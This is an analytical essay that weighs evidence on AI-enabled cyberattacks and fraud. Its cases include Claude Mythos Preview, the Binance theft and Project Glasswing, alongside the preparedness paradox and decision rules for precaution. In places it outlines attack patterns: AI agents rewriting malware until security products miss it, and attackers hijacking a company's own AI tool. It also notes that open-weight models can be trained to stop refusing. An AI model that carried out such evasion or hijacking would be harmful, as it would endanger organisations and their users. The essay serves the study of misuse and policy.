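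Klein and Beaumont could both be right. If AI does work that would have taken ten people, attackers can do a great deal of harm without any novel technique, and anyone looking only for novel techniques will miss it. The estimate of ten people is the weak point, because it comes from Anthropic alone. The 80 to 90% figure does not measure uplift, since ordinary scripts might have automated some of the same tasks. It is also unknown how many of the 30 targets a human team would have got into.

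Flossman's statement may have been true, since it covered only the cases OpenAI had disrupted. Each company sees only how its own models are used, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages. Some attackers may avoid the big American companies completely. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would pick a model whose maker was likely to notice them, and suspected that the hackers wanted the publicity. If so, hackers who want to stay hidden are probably using models that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot monitor.

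### How big a jump was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited "zero-days", flaws still unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a "step up" and found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

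*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on finding software flaws and exploiting them, two skills that an attack needs. Finding a flaw might mean spotting a line of code that an intruder could use to corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting that flaw means working out an input that corrupts the memory in a way that lets the intruder run commands.

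Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview's score in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that the models appeared to match because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and several benchmarks were close to saturation. Harder tests showed a difference. In one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail all ten about 35% of the time.

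The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite human researchers, but in curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it worked better than the AI tools the project had used before.

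The curl result does not show a marginal gain, but if earlier tools had already found nearly all the flaws, even a much better tool would find few. A fairer test would give an old and a new model the same budget and the same unaudited code. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview clearly improved at exploiting flaws, while its advantage in finding them probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

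### What hackers did with weaker models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes hacking that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used weaker Claude models, not Mythos or others of its class, and these were good enough to automate much of the work.

According to Anthropic, the method used in the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every type of hacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a gang known for data theft and extortion, stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about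 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

These cases are strong evidence that hackers could use AI this way, but poor evidence of how many did. Anthropic warns that they "aren't typical misuse". A broader sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. But the number of bans depends on how hard Anthropic looks, and a banned account may never have harmed anyone. Neither source gives the share of all cyberattacks that involve AI.

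### How much extra loss did AI cause?

The FBI counted AI-related losses separately for the first time in its report on online crime in 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) referred to AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses (4.3%).

Most of this money has little to do with the skills that the Mythos tests measured. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. These scams depend more on a convincing story than on software flaws. Including cases with no link to AI, they cost $8.6 billion, the most of any online crime on the FBI's list.

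The FBI said that the AI figure might be too low, and the trade publication SecureWorld (2026) called it "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure probably does understate losses in which AI played some part, because many victims cannot tell that a message or voice came from a machine. But it may not understate the losses that AI caused, because it may include the whole loss when a fraudster used a chatbot to write to someone who would have been fooled by a message written without one.

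The overall totals also don't show how much AI added to losses. Reported losses rose 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion, but complaints have been growing since the FBI's reporting centre opened in 2000. AI added about $1.7 billion if losses would have risen 16% without it, and nothing if they would have risen 26% anyway. The totals do make a very large effect unlikely, because AI could have doubled reported losses in 2025 only if they would otherwise have fallen by 37%.

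All of these figures also concern older models. The report came out in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by then the earliest losses it covered were 15 months old.

### The Binance theft

At the end of October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and people blamed AI almost at once. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one such warning on 30 October, four days before Binance explained how the theft had happened. On the day of that explanation, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier now" (*Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026).

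*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises Binance's account of the attack. In June an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's team. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, and at the second interview they set an assignment that contained malicious code. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer to take over two more. Nine days later they reached the tools that control Binance's cryptocurrency wallets and began moving money out. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied involvement.

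The hackers used AI as bait in June, and on 20 October they hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools to help them reach the other two computers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considered the hijacking the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he said "None of it required a model" about the other steps, which included the fake recruiter and the reused passwords.

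Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial reason to stress fake interviews. But the details Binance published support him, and North Korean hackers have used fake interviews for years. The hackers may still have used AI for steps that don't require it, such as writing the recruiter's messages, but the only AI in Binance's list of their techniques is Binance's own hijacked tool.

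None of the loss should count as harm from AI if the hackers could easily have reached the other two computers without the tool. If they could not have, arguably the whole $6.34 billion should count, or about $3.5 billion after subtracting what Binance and other platforms froze. The full amount is seven times all the AI-related losses the FBI counted for 2025, so a statistician's decision about this one theft could affect a year's total more than all other cases combined.

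Automated records are an unreliable guide to whether AI contributed to an attack. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) credits AI with "enabling large-scale attacks" in thefts of more than $600 million, including one from the platform Drift. Greig describes the Drift theft as a sophisticated operation involving fake companies but does not mention AI.

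The hijacked tool also falls outside most of the debate about misuse. Capability evaluations test whether a model could help an attacker break in, but not how much danger a company creates by giving its own AI tools access to its engineers' computers.

### How long the reassurances lasted

OpenAI's 2024 finding about GPT-4's hacking ability was probably right, and nothing later models did suggests that GPT-4 was a dangerous hacking tool. The finding of no significant attacks held for at most 19 months, until September 2025. The claim about novel techniques has held up better, but mainly because novelty was the wrong thing to look for. Evidence about extra losses was thin in 2024 and still is.

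Citing the 2024 findings was justified that spring but misleading by the end of 2025, although nothing in the original reports had become false. OpenAI's statement of October 2025 was already out of date as a description of hacking with AI in general on the day Flossman made it.

Such findings may not hold for 19 months, because progress comes in jumps. A review timed by the earlier trend would have come about seven months too late for Mythos Preview. It makes more sense to repeat tests of ability for each new frontier model. Evidence about use probably needs renewing every few months, since Anthropic saw a method spread in less than a year from one state-backed group to every type of hacker it investigated. Loss figures take longer to collect, so a yearly count may be the best available, but it would be far more useful if investigators also recorded what the AI did and whether the crime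 would have worked without it.

Warnings also go out of date. In June, Epoch AI expected that wide access to abilities like those of Mythos would lead to many more successful attacks unless software makers fixed flaws much faster. By August, Anthropic had found no hacking with models of that class, but it had also built safeguards into them to prevent hacking.

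## Could precautions explain why harm has not appeared?

Anthropic may have found no hacking with its Mythos-class models because its safeguards stopped it, or because hackers would have done little with the models anyway. Either explanation could also apply to other cases in the debate about AI where no harm was found, because AI companies have taken precautions of some kind since 2019.

### Why prevention can look like a false alarm

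Observed harm is what is left after prevention:

observed harm = harm without precautions − harm prevented

People can usually measure the harm that occurs but not the harm that precautions prevent. Suppose a bank records five frauds in a year. Its screening team may have stopped another 95, or it may have stopped none. The count is five either way, so a manager who wants to cut costs may see that fraud is rare and decide that the team isn't worth the expense.

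Many people call this the prevention paradox, but "preparedness paradox" is more exact. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had described a different prevention paradox in 1981: most cases of a disease can come from people at low risk, because there are so many of them.

Suppose a company releases a model with a safeguard, and three possibilities are equally likely: the model is harmless, it is dangerous but the safeguard works, or it is dangerous and the safeguard is useless. A dangerous model leads to an attack in 50% of years without a working safeguard and in 5% of years with one. After a year without an attack, the probability that the safeguard is useless falls from 33% to 20%, but the other two possibilities remain almost equally likely, at 41% for the harmless model and 39% for the working safeguard.

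| | Chance of an attack next year with the safeguard | Chance without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 18% | 33% |
| After one quiet year | 12% | 30% |
| After ten quiet years | 2% | 19% |

Ten years without measured harm are good evidence that AI is safe with the current precautions in place, but much weaker evidence that it would be safe without them. The absence of measured harm is therefore a weak argument for repealing a rule or dropping a safeguard. It is a stronger argument against adding another rule, because the existing precautions would stay in place.

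### When "it was prevented" is a fair reply

Sceptics reasonably object that "it was prevented" can excuse any failed prediction. If someone predicts disaster, sees none and credits the precautions, no year without disaster could count against their claim. The accusers Spee complained about argued in much the same way.

Researchers can test whether precautions prevented harm by looking for the evidence that prevention should leave. People or places without the precautions should suffer more harm. There may be records of attempts that the precautions stopped, or of near misses. Harm should also rise when the precautions lapse, as measles returns where vaccination rates fall.

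If a forecaster originally predicted harm unless people acted, and people did act, a year without harm is consistent with the forecast. The same year contradicts a forecast that harm would occur whatever people did.

### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s people feared that power stations, banks and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Organisations in the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs.

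*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of computer problems but no serious disruption. It concludes that the spending to prevent Y2K failures had been necessary.

John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's work on Y2K, agreed. He said in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January if people had stopped work two years earlier. He put the world's total spending at about $200 billion, while other estimates reached $500 billion or more. The government had forecast no major failures after the repairs, so Koskinen can fairly say that people averted a real danger, but the programmers who forecast disaster in spite of the repairs cannot make the same claim.

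The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) compares countries that made large repairs with those that did not. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem, yet neither had serious failures. Many small firms and schools also did nothing, and had few problems when they reopened in January 2000.

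Italy is an imperfect comparison because it also spent money on the Y2K problem. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) cites estimates that Italy spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, about half the $195 spent in the United States. Telephone lines are a rough substitute for the number of computers, which nobody knew. The full gap in spending was probably wider, because Americans had started earlier.

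Countries that started late also benefited from work done elsewhere. Koskinen gives the example of lifts. Experts at first thought lifts might stop, but about a year of testing showed that they were fine, so everyone who started later could skip them. Software tools for finding the fault also improved, and the cost of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two to a few cents.

Quiggin replies that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, each needing a check, knowledge borrowed from others should not have helped so much. He also argues that if waiting for other people's tools worked for Italy, Australia could have waited too. That is reasonable for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to write the tools and test the lifts.

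The best evidence on whether Year 2000 computer repairs prevented harm comes from tests in which people set clocks forward to simulate the new year. When Chrysler did this at a car factory in 1997, the security system shut down and let nobody in or out. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried it in 1998, its computers shut down the reactor. These tests showed what would have happened without repairs, which nobody could learn from the quiet New Year that followed them.

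Testing also showed that some fears were greatly exaggerated. In early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, would fail. By the end of the year, according to the Senate committee, tests implied a failure rate of 0.001%.

A few faults got through the precautions and did harm. A program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Thomas reports that staff realised only when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected babies. The calculation was routine and gave plausible answers, and the press had stopped covering such faults by then.

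Thomas ran a consulting firm's Y2K services, and Quiggin had predicted in 1999 that little would happen, so each is defending his own record. But they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin accepts that essential systems needed vigorous repair, but wanted everyone else to wait and fix whatever broke. Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. The tests and comparisons support repairing the large financial and control systems, and they also support Quiggin's view that small firms could wait.

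Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion went to each, partly because nobody had much reason to find out. Slate noted that no government, private or academic body had followed up the Senate's report by investigating the bug. Quiggin points out that anyone who recommended complete repairs could credit them for a quiet New Year, while those who recommended waiting would have been blamed for a failure.

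### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November.

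In August, OpenAI said that malicious use of the GPT-2 version it had just released could change its plans for the final version. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, and this had declined by mid-May. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

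The search could probably have found amateurs, who tend to discuss their plans in public, but it was much less likely to find governments or organised criminals. Solaiman and colleagues say so, and add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

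Casado counts GPT-2 among the false alarms. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, came close to that view when he told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, described the release as practice. He expected AI researchers to need precedents for handling dangerous work, and said OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

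The third reading is that OpenAI was right about the harm but expected it too early. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but getting consistently convincing text took a lot of human supervision. Later models needed far less supervision. In 2026, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to plant fabricated news stories, which is roughly what OpenAI had worried about in 2019.

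The evidence is against the idea that the delay itself prevented harm. Students had already published a similar model, and from November anyone could download the largest GPT-2 and use it without restrictions. If the delay had been preventing a surge in misuse, the surge should have come then, but nobody seems to have recorded one.

GPT-2 itself was therefore probably a false alarm, though a minor one, since the delay lasted only nine months. The episode is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's judgement was poor, because the company said it was unsure how to characterise the risk and gave no probability that could be compared with the outcome.

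### Blocked images, closed accounts and filtered questions

Twenty technology companies pledged in February 2024 to fight deceptive AI content in that year's elections. OpenAI later estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates and President Biden in the month before the vote.

The 250,000 requests that ChatGPT refused were attempts, but they do not amount to 250,000 prevented deepfakes. Many were probably jokes, and a single user could account for dozens. People whom ChatGPT refused could also use other tools. X had signed the pledge, yet from August 2024 its paying users could make pictures of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris with few limits, using the chatbot Grok. Kapoor and Narayanan also found that such fakes are cheap to make without AI, so a refusal did not necessarily prevent one.

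The 2026 midterms are a partial test of what happens when restraint weakens. Campaigns used AI much more freely than in 2024, and it still did not visibly decide the result. Refused image requests are therefore unlikely to be the main reason AI did not visibly decide the 2024 election. The refusals may have spared particular people from humiliating fakes, which is a good reason to block such requests even if doing so does not change any election result.

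Closing accounts can limit harm but is a poor explanation for a complete absence of it, because a company usually closes an account after somebody has misused it. Anthropic's bans for hacking-related activity show that many people were trying to misuse its models, but not how many gave up. A hacker who loses an account can open another or switch to a different model, so to learn how many stopped, companies would have to share information about whether the same hackers reappear.

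Participants in the Active Site biology trial used models without the usual filters, so the filters cannot explain why those models gave no significant advantage. The absence of biological attacks up to mid-2025 is probably due more to the difficulty of laboratory work and the small number of people who want to attempt an attack than to filters.

For newer models, the filters are a more plausible explanation. If Anthropic is right that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, a clean record since September 2026 is partly due to the filters. Citing that record as a reason to remove them would then be the mistake in the table. But Anthropic's judgement comes from its own tests, and counts of blocked questions would not confirm it, since students and researchers also ask about dangerous diseases.

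### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, while keeping it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that other developers would soon have similar models, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The project began with about 50 partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in June.

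The project could prevent attacks by fixing flaws before hackers find them, or by keeping the model away from hackers. The evidence on fixes is mixed. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

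Six months later the backlog was larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for the security company, called this "a staggering failure". Most of the findings were not yet public, and Anthropic had warned in May that it might be missing some patches. The list also leaves out much of what partners fix in their own code. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Even so, fixes on this scale cannot have made open-source software safe from a model like Mythos Preview.

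Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the "danger narrative" did not add up. But the rate could be low because Anthropic was telling maintainers about the flaws privately and withholding the model, or because the flaws were of little use to attackers. Comparing these flaws with equally serious ones that other researchers found and reported in the same way would help to distinguish the two explanations.

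There is better evidence that keeping the model from hackers mattered. The criminals and spies whom Anthropic caught using weaker Claude models had a motive to use a stronger one. Nobody knows how much more damage they would have done with it, and some might have got similar help from a competitor's model.

The number of findings marked as duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from two to about 1,670 between September and November, a small sign that withholding one model has limits. Garrity had warned that the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely it is that other people will find it, and some of them may be attackers.

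### Open-weight models as a comparison group

A company's filters and account bans work only on models that it runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing requests, and no company sees how they use it. If safeguards are preventing a lot of harm, people with equally capable open-weight models should be causing more harm than people who use the models that companies run.

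In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using openly available image models to make sexual abuse images of children. These models were good enough for the purpose and lacked safeguards, and harm followed quickly. The leading commercial image generators block such requests, which very probably prevents some of this material.

By 2025 the best open-weight models matched or beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, but nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to an open-weight model. If OpenAI's safeguards were the only thing preventing a catastrophe with GPT-4, unprotected models of the same ability should have led to harm by now. It is more likely that GPT-4 gave attackers little help, as OpenAI's testers had found.

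The same reasoning does not work for the newest closed models, because open-weight models are usually some months behind them. If a task requires more ability than any open-weight model has, the lack of recorded harm from open-weight models does not show whether a stronger model would be dangerous. A fair comparison has to wait until an open-weight model catches up. If that takes nine months, and gathering enough evidence takes another year, the comparison is complete 21 months after the closed model's release, when its developer has probably replaced it several times.

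Two problems could also make safeguards look less useful than they are. First, people who run a model on their own computers leave no records with an AI company, so investigators will miss more of the harm done with open-weight models. Second, like Italy in 1999, users of open-weight models get some protection from precautions that others have taken. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders from anyone, and once Mozilla has fixed a flaw, no hacker can exploit it, whatever model they use. The comparison can therefore show what a developer's own safeguards add, but not what would happen if nobody took precautions.

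Cybersecurity will offer a useful test as open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview. If successful attacks rise sharply, and investigators find these models on the attackers' computers, Anthropic's decision to withhold its model will look well founded. If a year passes with no such rise, that will be evidence for the sceptics, unless software makers have fixed most of the flaws by then. Either result will be hard to interpret unless investigators start recording, before the stronger open-weight models arrive, which models attackers use.

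## How much evidence should be needed before acting?

Comparing the harm from open-weight and closed models could take years, and governments and companies have to make decisions in the meantime. They can act without first agreeing that harm is likely. Most people who insure their homes against fire do not expect one, but they pay because a fire would cost them far more than the premium.

### A rule for weighing the odds

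The simplest version of this reasoning is to act if

p × e × L > C

A measure is worth taking if p × e × L is greater than C, where p is the chance of the harm if nobody acts, e is the share of the harm that the measure would avert, L is the size of the loss, and C is the full cost of the measure, including any benefits people give up because of it. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would avert 30% of a $1 trillion loss, or $300 billion. It is worth taking if p is above about 0.33%, so someone who is 99% sure that the harm will never happen could still support it.

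The table applies the rule to three measures against the same $1 trillion loss. The costs and shares are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Pays if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | $20 million | 1% | 0.2% |
| Testing and safeguards | $1 billion | 30% | 0.33% |
| Ban on new models | $200 billion | 80% | 25% |

A person who puts the risk at 1% should support the first two measures and oppose the ban, so the amount of evidence needed to justify acting on AI depends on the measure. To get from "the risk is low" to "the government should not restrict AI yet", the six-line argument from no measured harm needs at least rough figures for e, L and C.

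The share of risk that a safeguard averts, e, is easy to overstate. After the Active Site trial, forecasters lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophic outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%, but those figures cover outbreaks with or without AI. Suppose AI accounts for a tenth of the risk and a safeguard would stop half of that, making e 5%. At $1 trillion per outbreak, the safeguard was worth up to $150 million a year before the trial and $100 million after it, so the null result was a good reason to cut spending on it by a third but not to eliminate it.

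### When nobody knows the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not put numbers like these into the rule when the harm is human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they write that a forecaster can justify a probability only by past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

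A good track record doesn't show whose estimates of very rare dangers to believe. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second will greatly overstate those dangers. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a standard scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

Some of the disagreement may come from asking for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, because one side has a star, and at most 4 in 6, because two sides don't. A reasonable guess is 1 in 3. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence on both sides or almost no evidence at all.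 Lohn recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

The decision rule can still be useful when people disagree about p. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. If two people disagreed that much about the probability of the $1 trillion loss, a measure that averted 30% of it would be worth $300 million to one and $75 billion to the other. Both should accept it at any price below $300 million.

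A government that rejects the $1 billion measure because the risk is too small is acting as if p were below 0.33%, even if it has refused to estimate p.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments need more than a favourable calculation. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants a restriction has to justify the probability behind it. This is a serious argument about legitimacy and a reason to restrict people less, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

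Their essay also states that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. A reader objected in the comments that nobody can be confident about which policies raise this risk if nobody can estimate it. The objection seems right, because a claim that a restriction would increase the risk is a forecast about the same unprecedented event and needs the same support.

### The value of waiting

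In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements resolved the question, and waiting for them carried little risk because the possible impact was seven years away. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to be zero and further research could show this. They count catastrophes caused by AI systems with the wrong goals as speculative. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects giving such risks a lower priority.

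Whether to wait for more evidence depends on how good that evidence will be and how soon the harm could happen. Suppose a new kind of model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous one would do $100 billion of damage, and a rule costing $15 billion would prevent all of it. Imposing the rule at once would prevent $20 billion of expected damage, for an expected net benefit of $5 billion.

The government could instead wait a year for a trial and impose the rule only if the trial finds a danger. Say the trial has an 80% chance of finding one that exists, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of doing its damage before the year is over. The expected value of waiting is then

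20% × 90% × 80% × ($100 billion − $15 billion) = about $12 billion

Waiting is better here because the government will usually avoid paying for a rule it doesn't need. But if the trial has only a 30% chance of finding the danger, waiting is worth $4.6 billion, and acting at once is slightly better. Sceptics who ask for more evidence before acting should therefore want powerful trials and be willing to help pay for them.

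Waiting is also more attractive if the government can reverse a mistake, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Rules can be hard to undo as well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Rolling back the restrictions took court rulings and executive action. The essay *Radical Optionality* argues that because governments do not yet know which rules they will need, they should build the capacity to oversee AI now.

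### Tiny chances of vast losses

The rule gives strange results when the loss is enormous. If each life is worth $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The rule would then justify spending $1 billion on a measure that averted 30% of the risk if p were above one in 24 million. No evidence about AI could distinguish a probability of one in 24 million from one in 24 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely God is to exist, because the possible reward is infinite.

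When p is one in 24 million, the sign of e is also uncertain. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might make a catastrophe slightly less likely by keeping the technology from terrorists, or slightly more likely by leaving everyone dependent on those companies. Nobody can say which effect is larger, so the rule gives no guidance.

This objection does not apply to someone who puts the risk from AI at 5%, which is not a tiny probability. The dispute with that person is about whether the 5% has any basis. It seems sensible to ask for some evidence that a catastrophe could happen, such as a plausible account of how, before acting on the grounds that the loss would be so large.

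### The cost of each kind of mistake

Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements about this risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so someone has to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

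Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real harm. It is then better to act if

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this means acting when the harm is more likely than not. If missing a harm is 99 times worse than a false alarm, it means acting when the probability of harm reaches 1%. This is equivalent to the earlier decision rule, because a false alarm wastes C and a missed harm loses a net benefit of eL − C.

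The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it, instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. That is true, but a scientist who reports a range and explains where it came from still leaves most of the decision to others.

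Douglas gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that many of the choices never reach the people who decide. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Experts re-examined the slides in 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 count, at the paper industry's request, disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count.

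A pathologist will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is by classing every doubtful growth as harmless, or more dangerous by classing them all as cancer. Either policy could be reasonable, but an official who sees only the final count cannot tell which one the pathologist followed. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would have helped less than usual, because rats on higher doses had other liver damage that revealed which rats they were.

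The study's size involved a similar choice. It used 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra case of cancer per hundred rats. A risk of that size would be serious if millions of people were exposed. But a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million, so ruling out such a small risk would have been very expensive.

Researchers make similar choices when they test AI. The Active Site researchers had to decide what counted as choosing the right laboratory materials, and later reviewers decided differently. OpenAI had to pick a threshold for its biology trial of GPT-4, and by Douglas's argument, it should have considered whether a false alarm or a missed danger would do more damage.

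### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting before the science is settled. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

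The Rio version rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay but does not require any particular action. The full argument from no measured harm is compatible with it, because someone who believes a risk is too low to justify action is not appealing to uncertainty. The short version of the argument, in which nobody may act until someone has measured the risk, conflicts with it.

Strong versions go much further. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, an activity should not go ahead when people do not fully understand its possible harms. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes another version, under which people should phase out or greatly restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe through a "scientifically plausible mechanism", even if no one has shown that the catastrophe is likely.

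The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. A regulator who delays a new drug protects people from its side effects but lets others die of the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Taken literally, a strong precautionary principle forbids both the activity and the measure against it, so it cannot guide a decision. Sunstein accepts the weak version as a truism, and he also accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability is unknown.

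The objection applies to AI. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, it kept the model from criminals, but also from most of the people who could have used it to find flaws in their own software. An assessment of that decision should count both effects. Counting only the first is the same mistake a sceptic makes by counting the drawbacks of regulation and ignoring those of waiting.

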